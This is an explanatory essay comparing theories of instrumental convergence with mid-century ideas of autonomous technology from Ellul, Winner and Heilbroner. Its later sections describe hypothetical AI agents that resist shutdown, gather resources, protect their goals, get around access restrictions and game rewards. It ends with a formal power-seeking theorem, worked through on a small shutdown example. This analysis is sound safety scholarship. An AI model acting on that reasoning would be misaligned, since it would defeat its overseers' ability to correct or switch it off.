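# Instrumental convergence and older theories of technology out of control

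## What do the two kinds of argument claim, and what terms do they use?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that artificial agents with very different purposes would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and gaining power. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have relied on it since about 2008. The idea of autonomous technology is older and was most prominent between the 1950s and the 1970s. Its defenders held that technology develops and operates by its own requirements, outside effective human direction. Both ideas describe how people might lose control of things they have made, and both often use the image of servants that stop obeying. But the older argument is about technology as a whole in modern society, while the newer one is about individual artificial agents.

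### The two arguments

Defenders of the older argument use "technology" to mean much more than machines. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) includes devices, the skills and routines for using them, organisations such as factories and bureaucracies, and the networks that join people to equipment across great distances. Jacques Ellul, the French writer from whom Winner mainly took the idea, used "technique" in a similarly broad sense, for all rational methods aimed at efficiency, of which machines are only a part. Defenders of the argument claim that technology in this broad sense now sets its own direction, even if no machine has a mind or a goal. In their view, engineers, managers and ministers still make decisions, but they do so to meet the requirements of systems already in place, and the purposes people began with count for less and less.

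The newer argument starts from a single machine that is very good at finding ways to reach a harmless goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot chooses its actions by how much chess they lead to, it will act to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play once it is off. It will also try to get more energy and matter, which would help it play, with no built-in concern for whoever loses them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues more generally that some intermediate goals help with almost any final aim, so sufficiently intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever their final aim is. If that is right, giving a powerful system a harmless goal is not enough to make it harmless.

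### From Butler to Bostrom

The worry is much older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", that described machines as a new line of evolving creatures that might one day overtake people. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned machines for fear of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* counts the novel as a turning point. According to the entry, most thinkers from Francis Bacon in the 1620s until well into the nineteenth century saw technology as the means to human flourishing, and critics predominated for about a century after Butler.

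Ellul's main book on technique came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, and Winner's *Autonomous Technology* followed in 1977. The field of science and technology studies (STS) formed during the 1980s. Its researchers looked closely at how particular technologies came about, and many concluded that Ellul and Winner had left out the people who shape technology.

The newer argument came from a different group, people trying to build intelligent machines or predict what such machines would do. Omohundro (2007) set it out in a short paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. Bostrom named it instrumental convergence four years later.

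### Goals, systems and the people around them

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. Bostrom's everyday example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone cares about tax returns as such, but a parent saving for a child's education and a gambler saving for a weekend in Las Vegas will both file one, because failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with either plan. The example also shows convergence among humans on a small scale, since different plans lead to the same instrumental goal. Bostrom chose it partly to correct Omohundro's term "drives", which suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without feeling an urge to do so, and an agent can likewise pursue an instrumental goal just because its plans require it.

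A *goal-directed system* is one that selects actions by their expected effect on an outcome and changes its actions when obstacles appear. A car's route planner, for example, compares roads by expected arrival time and finds another route when the police close a bridge. A toaster does neither, and a thermostat is in between, since it corrects the temperature when the room cools but cannot look for another heat source when the boiler fails. Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system is close to this one, and he thinks the same pressures apply however the system is built, whether as a neural network or a theorem prover. He also expects a powerful enough system to treat a safeguard roughly as the route planner treats the closed bridge. If its makers deny it access to its own code, and access would help with its goal, he expects it to look for a way around the restriction.

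*Misalignment* is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. The standard fable is Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Adam Elkus retells in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019). A novice magician enchants a broom to do the housework and cannot make it stop. He chops it in half, but each half becomes a working broom, and the house floods twice as fast. The broom carries out its order without malice, but the order left out most of what the apprentice cared about. Similarly, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever its sensors register no dirt can earn the reward by switching off the sensors. Elkus mentions stories of robots that learned to do this.

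Many of the things that worried Winner were *sociotechnical systems*, in which people, organisations and machines work together as one unit. The usual example is an electricity network, which includes turbines, cables, control-room staff, repair crews, regulators, a billing department and millions of households. The participants have many different purposes (the company wants revenue, the regulator wants reliability, the household wants a warm kitchen), but the network itself need not have a goal in the sense that the route planner does.

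STS examines how social and political values affect research and invention, and how the results then affect society. One example is the difficulty ordinary people have in keeping a home computer secure. Elkus discusses a composite character called Jessica, a teenager with an old hand-me-down laptop, no money for antivirus software and no time to learn how the free alternatives work. Her laptop ends up recording her through its camera. Elkus traces part of the trouble to the military and industrial origins of computer security, a field whose designers assumed that they were protecting large organisations against foreign intelligence services. Products built on that assumption then failed people like Jessica. An STS researcher would want to know who made the assumption and who had no say in it.

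### What drives technology, and what technology does

*Autonomous technology*, as defined above, is a thesis about what drives technical change. *Technological determinism* is the thesis that technology shapes society far more than society shapes technology. The two are easy to confuse, and many authors use "determinism" for both. Winner uses "autonomous technology" more broadly, as a general label for every view on which technology has escaped human control. The distinction matters because evidence against one thesis may not count against the other.

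Winner divides the strong form of determinism into two hypotheses. The first is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting everything else in its life. The second is that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, illustrate the idea with the stirrup, which the historian Lynn White had argued created feudal society. In his account, stirrups let a rider strike hard without falling off, which made heavy cavalry worth having. Heavy cavalry was so expensive in horses, armour and training that society had to reorganise itself around a landed class of warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup may have done this among the Franks but had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, so other conditions must have mattered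 too. White's argument is only about the stirrup's effects, so it would be equally strong if Frankish nobles had deliberately commissioned the stirrup.

MacKenzie and Wajcman come close to holding determinism without autonomy. They think determinism is partly right as a theory of society, because technologies alter how people live together, and a society that adopts one may be choosing more than it realises. They reject it as a theory of technology because they deny that technical change is an independent force from outside society. An example of this combination would be a country whose government freely chooses motorways over railways, and whose towns then grow around the motorways for a century.

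An argument from 1922, which MacKenzie and Wajcman also discuss, illustrates autonomy without determinism. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas held that once the boat and the steam engine existed, the steamboat was inevitable, and they cited the many inventions that several people had made independently. (MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that these supposed duplicates often differ in important ways.) Someone could accept Ogburn and Thomas's argument and still think that law, religion and markets decide what a steamboat does to a country, or whether the country uses steamboats at all. Winner quotes the usual slogan for this attitude, that a new device "merely opens a door".

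In Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary examines a video that US Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. On Zachary's reading, Sanders presents AI as a force that acts on Americans from outside, with nobody in charge of it, although most academic specialists now think that society shapes technology. Zachary calls Sanders's view determinism. But Sanders also insists that the worst outcomes are avoidable, and proposes a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund national health care. His position looks more like autonomy without determinism, in which the technology comes whether or not anyone chose it, but legislators still decide much of what it does to people.

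Instrumental convergence is a different kind of claim from either of these. Someone could believe that engineers freely chose every feature of an AI system and that most technologies have modest social effects, and still accept that this system would resist being switched off.

### Three senses of "out of control"

Calling something "out of control" can mean that nobody understands it. Winner borrows an example from the social critic Paul Goodman, in which most people are helpless when a complicated machine breaks down and have to call in an expert. Experts are just as helpless outside their own narrow specialties. Each part of the system may have someone who understands it, but nobody understands the whole.

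It can also mean that nobody steers the process as a whole. For example, no one steers a traffic jam, although every driver in it steers a car. This can happen even when people understand the process quite well, as they do with traffic jams.

"Out of control" can also mean that the thing works against those who try to steer it. A cat that has learned to recognise its travelling basket will anticipate a trip to the vet and hide under the bed to prevent it. A traffic jam may be hard for police to clear, but the cars do not regroup to stop them.

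The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, worried about both of these last two. His worry about steering appears in a 1947 passage, quoted by Winner, where he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new field even if they wished to, because doing so would only hand it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Later, as Elkus recounts, Wiener asked how a creator could lose a game to its own creature, and gave three conditions under which it can happen: the legal moves are knowable, there is a clear measure of better and worse moves, and the player can adjust its play to score higher. A designer who understands such a machine's rules perfectly may still lose to it.

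The older argument uses the first two senses, mainly the absence of steering. Winner's examples are weapons systems and road networks that grow by their own momentum, side effects that nobody intended, and organisations that respond only to their internal requirements. He writes that reports of autonomous technology sometimes amount to "the slave will not obey", which sounds like active resistance, but none of his examples involves a machine that detects an attempt at correction and counteracts it. He discusses the living, rebellious machines of fiction at length, but as symbols. On this reading, the life that people see in their machines is human life that has passed into them and slipped from human direction. Winner says that vulgar science fiction makes the mistake of supposing that this life arises by itself.

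The newer argument depends on the last sense, taken literally. Omohundro's chess robot acts to stop its owner from unplugging it because its goal is to play chess, and it would play less if it were turned off. This can happen even if its makers understand it. In fact, Bostrom offers instrumental convergence as a way to predict some of what a very intelligent agent would do, even when its inner workings are opaque and its final goals unknown. The robot also isn't adrift like the jam, since it selects each action for its effect on the number of games it will play.

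## What did the older theorists mean when they said technology was out of control?

Ellul's technique has no goal like the chess robot's, so he has to explain the loss of control differently. In *The Technological Society*, the English version of his 1954 book, he argues that people give up their choices one at a time. They adopt the most efficient method for a task, usually for good reasons, and the methods they have already adopted then determine most of what they do next. Winner took over much of this argument but dropped some of its boldest claims and explained how it would work in an electricity company or a space agency.

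### Ellul's account of technique

Ellul uses "technique" broadly, to include filing systems, military drill and advertising as much as steam engines. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter in *Technique and Control*, ties the idea more closely to organisations, which develop such methods to reach their goals with as little waste as possible.

Ellul's argument starts from what he calls automatism. Suppose a hospital compares two ways of sterilising its instruments. If one kills more bacteria, costs less and takes half the time, the measurements settle the choice without any deliberation. Ellul thinks most practical decisions in modern life are like this. Experts can find the "one best way" to do the job, and a manager who prefers another way has to defend that preference against the figures. In a passage that Winner quotes, Ellul calls the human being in this position "a device for recording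 effects and results", and adds that a machine could do the same work.

But choice disappears here only if everyone already agrees on what to measure. The same passage describes someone who abandons a method that is excellent from one point of view because it is less efficient from another, and somebody must have preferred the second point of view. Ellul answers that modern societies no longer argue about which to prefer. He says people still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, but the words have lost their content and people no longer use them to choose between methods. This claim about a whole culture is much more doubtful than the claim that measurement can settle a choice between two sterilisers.

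Techniques also multiply without anyone planning the total, which Ellul calls self-augmentation. Thousands of people make small improvements to the methods they work with, and each improvement tends to create a problem or an opportunity for somebody else. Winner borrows an example from the historian David Landes. Textile machinery in the industrial revolution needed power, so mill owners wanted coal and steam engines. The engines needed iron, and ironmaking needed more coal. Steam made factory towns possible, and the towns used more iron in their mills and water systems. All these goods had to be transported, so railways and steamships became worth building, and they needed iron and coal too. A mill owner could freely choose to buy a spinning machine in 1790 without choosing the railways it would help bring about.

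Because techniques need one another in this way, Ellul treats them as a single whole, a property he calls monism. Neighbouring electricity networks, for instance, may start out separate, but separation raises costs and makes the lines harder to route, so engineers press to connect them. The whole then spreads to new countries and new parts of life, which Ellul calls universalism. Winner quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg as saying that once science and industry had made some nations dominant, other nations had to adopt both, whether or not their own traditions favoured doing so. Within a country, Ellul thinks techniques work well only when they cover very large numbers of people and use as much data as possible, so they extend to schools, offices and entertainment too.

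If people choose methods by measurement, each method depends on the others, and no country or activity stays outside, then nobody can judge the whole from an independent position. This is what Ellul means by the autonomy of technique. A church or a parliament may object to a technique, but he thinks the objection will have little effect unless the objectors can restate it as a claim about results. He also thinks people lose exactly as much autonomy as technique gains.

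As Winner reads Ellul, people desire, think and decide at every step, and technique advances only by satisfying social needs. Ellul's complaint is that life among techniques has already shaped people's desires. This makes the theory hard to refute, since he can treat any apparent act of free choice as a product of adaptation. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, list autonomy and determinism as separate theses in his work. The steps from automatism onwards are an argument for autonomy only.

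### Heilbroner, Galbraith and Mumford

Ellul gave many examples but no rule for which machine would come next. The American economist Robert Heilbroner proposed one in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist, and asked whether the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill. He thought it did. In his view, technology advances along one main path, and a society must master steam before it can build hydroelectric plants and live with electricity before it can develop nuclear power.

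Like Ogburn and Thomas, Heilbroner cited inventions that several people had made independently. He added that technology seldom leaps ahead (nobody in 1700 tried to get power from the atom) and that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what will be possible in 25 or 50 years. He admitted that this evidence was far from proof and that he knew of no empirical studies. His reasons for expecting inventions to follow a sequence are more convincing than his evidence that they do. People cannot build something until they know how, and knowledge accumulates slowly. They also need skilled workers and supporting industries. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who needed their engines to be commercially useful, struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. Steam power could not become an industrial technology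 until other firms could work metal accurately and in quantity.

Even if Heilbroner is right about the order in which technologies develop, no society has to take the next step. He restricted the claim to societies that want to develop productive technology, and he accepted that governments and markets affect its direction. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and England without catching on, then succeeded in America, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He also thought that Marx had tied machines too tightly to a class system, since the Soviet Union called itself socialist and had much the same machines as the older capitalism. He wrote that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager, rather than the industrial capitalist.

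Heilbroner gives a historical explanation for why technology seems to arrive as if from outside. In a market economy, firms adopt whatever technology is profitable, and nobody decides what they adopt in total. Governments that believe in laissez-faire do little to soften the consequences. People then experience technical change as an impersonal force, although it consists entirely of what other people have done. Heilbroner concluded that determinism is the problem of a particular epoch, in which technical change has accelerated while the means of guiding it are still "rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public gained far more control. His view is milder than Ellul's because it allows that the problem could be solved. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Heilbroner's article with renewing the debate about determinism among historians of technology.

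John Kenneth Galbraith, another American economist, published *The New Industrial State* in the same year and was struck by how much large firms plan. A new car takes years of specialised work and a great deal of capital before anyone buys one, and a firm that has invested this much does not want to leave prices and sales to chance. In Winner's summary, Galbraith describes three ways a firm can escape the market. It can buy its suppliers or outlets, grow large enough to dictate terms to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and amounts in advance. Firms can also try to influence customers. The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic* contrasts the textbook sequence, in which firms try to meet consumers' existing preferences, with Galbraith's "revised sequence", in which firms start from what they can make and then shape the demand for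 it. Galbraith traced all this to "the imperatives of technology and organization", as quoted in The New York Review of Books, and thought ideology had little to do with it.

Critics seriously weakened this theory. *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (Skidelsky, 1996) reports their view that Galbraith had exaggerated the power of the largest companies and underrated markets, consumers and governments. They also argued that he had assumed a steady trend towards concentration that did not exist, and had never explained how the plans of separate companies added up to a planned system. Looking back after fifty years, a writer on the blog Digitopoly (2017) found that Galbraith's prediction had not come true. General Motors, one of his examples of a firm that had mastered its market, went bankrupt in 2009. Large firms may want to escape the market as much as he said, but they succeed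 less reliably than he thought.

Lewis Mumford, an American critic and historian of technology, described a "megamachine", an organisation made mainly of people whom rulers drill to work as its parts. His early example was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids, and he thought modern states had rebuilt the megamachine with better equipment. He did not think it was too late to turn back, however. Winner reports that he wanted the West to return to an older tradition of technology modelled on living things and human needs, and believed this would take something like a religious conversion.

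### Drift and the technological imperative

Winner quotes Heilbroner's conclusion about the historical epoch and suggests that "technological drift" may be a better name for it than determinism. He pictures many innovations, each introduced for some narrow reason, whose results combine in ways nobody foresaw, rather than one process that follows a law to its end.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sami of northern Finland (Winner calls them Skolt Lapps). In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the district for fishing trips, and the reindeer herders soon saw that it could replace their sleds and skis. With snowmobiles they could round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to the animals, which went half wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the mechanised round-ups put too much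 strain on pregnant females. Snowmobiles and fuel cost money, so many families had to sell their animals and leave herding, and some of the men became wage labourers. A community that had been highly equal soon had clear winners and losers. Nobody had chosen these effects when the herders adopted a faster way to herd reindeer.

Concern about unintended consequences is not modern. Winner cites Solon of Athens, who warned that no one can tell how an action will end once it has begun, and Machiavelli, who compared fortune to a river in flood. He thinks the attitude toward such consequences is new. Engineers and investors generally expect an invention to do more than they planned, and they count on the extra benefits without knowing what these will be. They also make little effort to prevent the extra harms. In his phrase, the unintended consequences are "not not intended". He therefore calls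 drift a voluntary determinism, which people accept under the name of progress as long as they don't insist on knowing the outcome too early. He notes that American children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists began studying its effects on them.

Drift also weakens interest-group politics, an ordinary democratic remedy. The usual theory assumes that people notice a threat to their interests, organise and bargain. If the harm appears only after everyone has bought the machine, the people it hurts organise too late to change the decision and can only ask for compensation.

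The technological imperative concerns what people have to provide for a technology to work. Winner defines technologies as structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments. A car is useless without fuel, roads, repair shops and the factories that supply them all, so a country that decides to rely on cars commits itself to supplying these things as well, whether or not it has thought about them. New techniques can even create shortages. Winner points out that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them. Sometimes people make the necessary changes before the technology arrives. Countries that set out to industrialise studied those that had already done so and began to remake their schools, families and loyalties.

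The requirement is less absolute than the word "imperative" suggests. People have to build power stations only if they want electricity. Winner recognizes this, and says that the same logic holds for any serious commitment, such as having a child. It has so much force in the case of technology because people come to depend on the technology for their survival. Once homes and hospitals run on electricity, a person who questions the next power station seems to be questioning heat and light, and so the requirement turns into a moral standard. People can still choose otherwise, but they would now lose more by doing so, and they seldom discuss the alternative.

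### When people fit the ends to the means

*Reverse adaptation* is Winner's term for adjusting human ends to match the available means. A person who wants to get about could do so in many ways. In a country built around roads, that want becomes a want for a car, and then a practical interest in motorways and cheap petrol. Winner jokes that every time he switches on his electric typewriter, he votes for the whole network of the New York power company Consolidated Edison.

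Tests can have the same effect. American college entrance examinations in the 1970s relied on multiple-choice answers that a computer could score, but such answers can't show whether someone writes well. Schools had begun to adapt their teaching to the examinations that were meant to measure it. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the examination did not require it.

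Winner offers two explanations of why people go along with this. The psychological one, which comes from Kenneth Keniston's studies of alienated young people, is that people who have to be efficient and controlled at work carry the habit into the rest of their lives, where it crowds out play and feeling. The other is that institutions set up decisions so that only questions of method are considered. A committee can debate which of two machines is faster, but it has no procedure for asking whether the job is worth doing.

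Winner's more original claim is about large systems. During the twentieth century, engineers and managers joined equipment and organisations that had once worked separately into large networks that could do far more. The parts of such a network depend on one another, and the network depends on others outside it, as a steelworks depends on railways and a power supply. Whoever runs the network is exposed to failures by people they do not control, so they try to bring what they depend on under their control by buying the mine, signing a long contract or taking over the neighbouring line. Winner calls this combination of foresight and control "planning". He thinks a system this large can hardly do without planning, because it would otherwise fail at its tasks or break up.

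The next step leads to reverse adaptation. If the aim is to remove uncertainty, the system's purposes are a source of it. Customers may stop wanting the product, voters may want the money spent on something else, or a new minister may change the instructions. To the people who have to keep the network running, a public that can change its mind is a risk like an unreliable coal supplier. One solution is to manage what the public wants in the same way as the coal supply, as another input to the plan.

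This last step is weaker than the earlier ones. Managers who face uncertain demand can instead hold reserves, insure themselves, diversify or build equipment that is easy to convert. A bakery that loses customers usually just bakes less bread. Winner's argument requires systems that are too large and too specialised to adjust in these ways, and managers with the money and influence to sway their customers and the politicians they answer to. Some organisations meet these conditions, but how many do is an empirical question.

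### Five patterns and the case of NASA

Winner lists five forms of reverse adaptation. Several resemble the instrumental goals that Omohundro expects machines to pursue, although Winner does not assume that machines want anything.

The people who run a large system may take control of the markets they depend on. Here Winner follows Galbraith closely and dismisses as nostalgia the idea that markets can discipline large systems, so what happened to General Motors counts against him too. People who run these systems may also gain influence over the politicians and officials who are supposed to limit them. Winner's examples are American railways, oil companies, public utilities, and food and drug producers. He finds public agencies even better examples, and names the Army Corps of Engineers as one that could write its own instructions. He claims that regulation goes this way often enough for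 people to find it normal, but not that it always does.

Once an organisation achieves its purpose, its staff have to find another. Winner's main example is the American space agency NASA, which in the 1960s assembled an enormous workforce and highly specialised equipment for the definite goal of landing people on the Moon. If NASA were simply a tool, the government would have retired it after the landings or given it some other job that the public wanted done. Instead, NASA itself proposed a space shuttle, a system of aircraft that could take off vertically or from short runways, missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. Winner writes that the basic argument for every project was that the country should not let this team of people, skills and machines fall apart. Within a decade, preserving the organisation built up to reach the Moon had become a reason for new missions.

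Winner hypothesizes from cases like this that if people consider a system important to society, and it needs a new purpose to survive, they will support that purpose whatever its value to society. He thinks military aircraft illustrate this. The nation may not need a new bomber, but the manufacturers need the contract, and Seattle and Los Angeles depend on the manufacturers. NASA is a more mixed case than he suggests. The agency got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 1 per cent ten years later, and no astronaut went to Mars. Winner could reply that the public no longer considered NASA so important. That would save the hypothesis, but it would also mean that the public was still deciding how large the agency should be.

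Managers may also cultivate the needs that their systems serve, through advertising and product design. Winner refuses to call such needs false, because a man who says he absolutely must have an automatic garage door opener really does want one. But he would probably not have wanted it if nobody had been selling it, so his want gives the sellers no independent guidance about what to make. Winner accepts that people have always wanted what their society had to offer, but he argues that companies now stimulate wants far more deliberately than anyone did before.

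The remaining pattern is the search for a crisis. When growth slows, the people in charge can look for a threat or a shortage that justifies more of it. They can do this without lying, because they know much more about their operations than outsiders do and can choose which facts to publicise. Winner says the US Department of Defense could always find that a "gap" had opened in the area where it wanted new weapons, and that this worked best when the armed forces on two continents could each point to what the other was building. American power companies similarly warned of an energy crisis while spending millions to advertise luxury appliances that used more electricity. The public could see that power was short, but didn't have the information to ask why, or what else the country might do about it.

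### How far Winner's claims go

When Winner writes that "the system" seeks, decides and discovers, he means a sociotechnical system, with the people in it "fully present, acting, and thinking". He attributes the behaviour to the system as a whole, without claiming that organisations have minds of their own. NASA could act to preserve itself without any single engineer wanting it to survive by any means, as long as enough people had their own reasons to look for the next project.

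He also denies that the patterns are universal. Large systems sometimes do what their founders or the public want, and there are mixed cases. He hypothesises that reverse adaptation will become more common as large systems come to dominate more areas of life. He suggests testing this by working out how much of the US federal budget, or of a year's consumer spending, reflects the process, but he leaves the test to others. The five patterns therefore rest on examples that he picked because they fit. To find out how common the patterns are, an investigator would have to choose a list of large organisations without regard to how they behaved, then count the ones that shrank or closed when their work was done.

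Winner disagrees with Ellul about how this process ends. Ellul expected the connections among transport, energy, industry and other systems to multiply until the state controlled them all, since only the state could coordinate them in one plan. Winner thinks the theory implies that, shortly before this happened, there would be a number of very large systems whose managers had learned to protect themselves from outside control and had both the motive and the power to resist it. These managers may well demand subsidies and favourable laws from the state, but they do not give it control of their affairs in return.

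This also changes what he means by technocracy. Winner thinks it doesn't require experts to take over from politicians, as people usually imagine. Senators from either party, with no technical training, can see that the electricity supply has to keep up with demand and that the aircraft plant employs half the town, and they will vote accordingly. He says the same would hold after a revolution, because workers' representatives who took charge of the same systems would have to take roughly the same steps to keep them going. This is where he is closest to Ellul, and also where the missing test matters most. To show that it makes little difference who is in charge, one would need to compare countries that had similar technology and very different rulers. Heilbroner briefly compared Russia and America in this way, and concluded only that the two seemed to be developing similar social problems.

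### The life in the machine

Winner calls the theme of living machines in fiction "technological animism", and he interprets the life in them as human activity that people have handed over. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, engineers record the movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, and use the recording to run the machines without him. Rudy later puts a coin in a player piano, watches the keys go up and down, and says you can almost see a ghost sitting there. The piano is repeating what a pianist once played, just as the factory machines repeat Rudy's movements.

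In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", people live underground, where a Machine brings them everything they need, and they have become too weak and incurious to manage without it. Winner notices that many such stories treat vitality as a fixed quantity, so that people lose whatever they put into the machine. This is effective in fiction but doubtful as a general rule, since people can also gain abilities from machines, as when someone learns the piano from recordings. The stories are more realistic about dependence. People who stop doing something for themselves may forget how to do it, and then they can no longer threaten to do without the supplier.

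Marx used similar images of factory machinery that drains the life of the worker, but he insisted that the capitalist controlled it. Ellul names no such master, so he can be criticized for writing as if an abstraction had intentions, as when he says that technique "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without". Winner defends him on two grounds. The first is that social scientists talk the same way about society, the family and bureaucracy, and could hardly avoid it, since nobody can point to the whole of such a thing. The second is that the human qualities Ellul gives to technique are his thesis. Winner says people have put so much of their activity into methods and machines, and adapted themselves so closely to them, that technique now looks human and people look technical.

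The comparison with social science helps Ellul only if his sentences, like those of social scientists, can be restated as claims about what people do. When a sociologist writes that the family passes on its values, a reader can turn this into a claim about what parents say and do to their children, and then check it. We can do the same with some of Ellul's sentences. "Technique tolerates no judgment from without" might mean that administrators, engineers and customers rarely reject an efficient method on moral grounds, and that those who do tend to lose business or promotion to those who don't. Evidence could contradict that claim, and it may be true only of some industries.

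## Why would agents with very different goals all seek power, and how much has been proved?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about how an agent would plan, so parts of it can be proved mathematically, whereas Ellul's claims about technique concern how people behave and have to be tested through history and observation. If we assume that an agent always takes the action that leads to the most of what it values, we can prove which action it would take in a given setting, and sometimes what most such agents would do. Computer scientists and philosophers have proved several results of this kind since 2019. The results support part of what Omohundro and Bostrom claimed, but they fall well short of showing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity.

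### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that a system will have "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers could remove a drive if they knew how. The first drive he describes is self-improvement. A chess robot that finds a faster way to search through positions will play better in every later game, so it has reason to study its own workings and improve them early. He also expects such a system to make its goals precise by expressing them as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a score. An agent without a consistent rule can waste its resources. If it prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, it will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. An agent that has a rule also has reason to protect it, because a chess robot reprogrammed to play draughts would play less chess.

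The drives to survive and to gather resources have caused the most alarm. In a later piece, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro points out that a system can protect itself by placing copies of itself far apart, so that losing one matters less. Even then, it would usually try to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. Resources are useful to the chess robot because it needs computing power to choose its moves and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

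Bostrom's list is similar: survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He combines it with his *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like that than one with human values. He draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate anyone. On that view, a machine could know everything about what people value without caring about any of it.

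Survival is on the list because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if it is still around. The chess robot resists being unplugged for the same reason. An agent also has reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because if it still wants paperclips tomorrow, it will make more of them. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving goals may be more basic than survival, because a program can copy itself and a copy with the same goal will continue the work. Greater intelligence improves the agent's plans, whatever they are for. Better technology lets it get more of what it wants from the same materials, and resources give it more materials.

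He allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might change its goals because it already has a goal about them, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

Bostrom's thesis is that certain things make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different goals and circumstances, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He also suggests two other ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. One is to trust that competent designers gave it the goal they intended. The other, if engineers copied it from a human brain, is to assume that it inherited human motives.

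### Carlsmith's six premises

Neither Omohundro's paper nor Bostrom's sets out every step from these instrumental goals to a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates his argument as six claims about what will be true by 2070:

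1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and that plan and act towards goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole is disempowered.
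6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

In Carlsmith's own version, each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can multiply the probabilities to get the probability of the conclusion. Someone who gives every premise 80 per cent ends up with about 26 per cent for the conclusion. If any premise gets only 10 per cent, the conclusion can't get more than that. Instrumental convergence supports the fourth premise directly, since power would help misaligned systems with very different goals. It also supports the third, because if power helps with nearly every useful goal, designers will struggle to find one that doesn't make power attractive.

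### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the first general proof of something like convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by collecting rewards. The model has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues keep the states and actions fixed, vary the reward function, and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

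They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and being tied to a chair takes it away. In symbols, the power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot control where it already is. The formula averages over the reward functions the agent might have. γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

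A small case shows how the theorem works. An agent can let its operators shut it down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three others, A, B and C. It is patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. Of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, 6 put shutdown first and 18 put A, B or C first. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, staying on is optimal for three quarters of goals, even if the agent has no fear of death. Staying on also gives it more power. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average reward for shutdown is 1/2, while the average for the best of A, B and C is 3/4.

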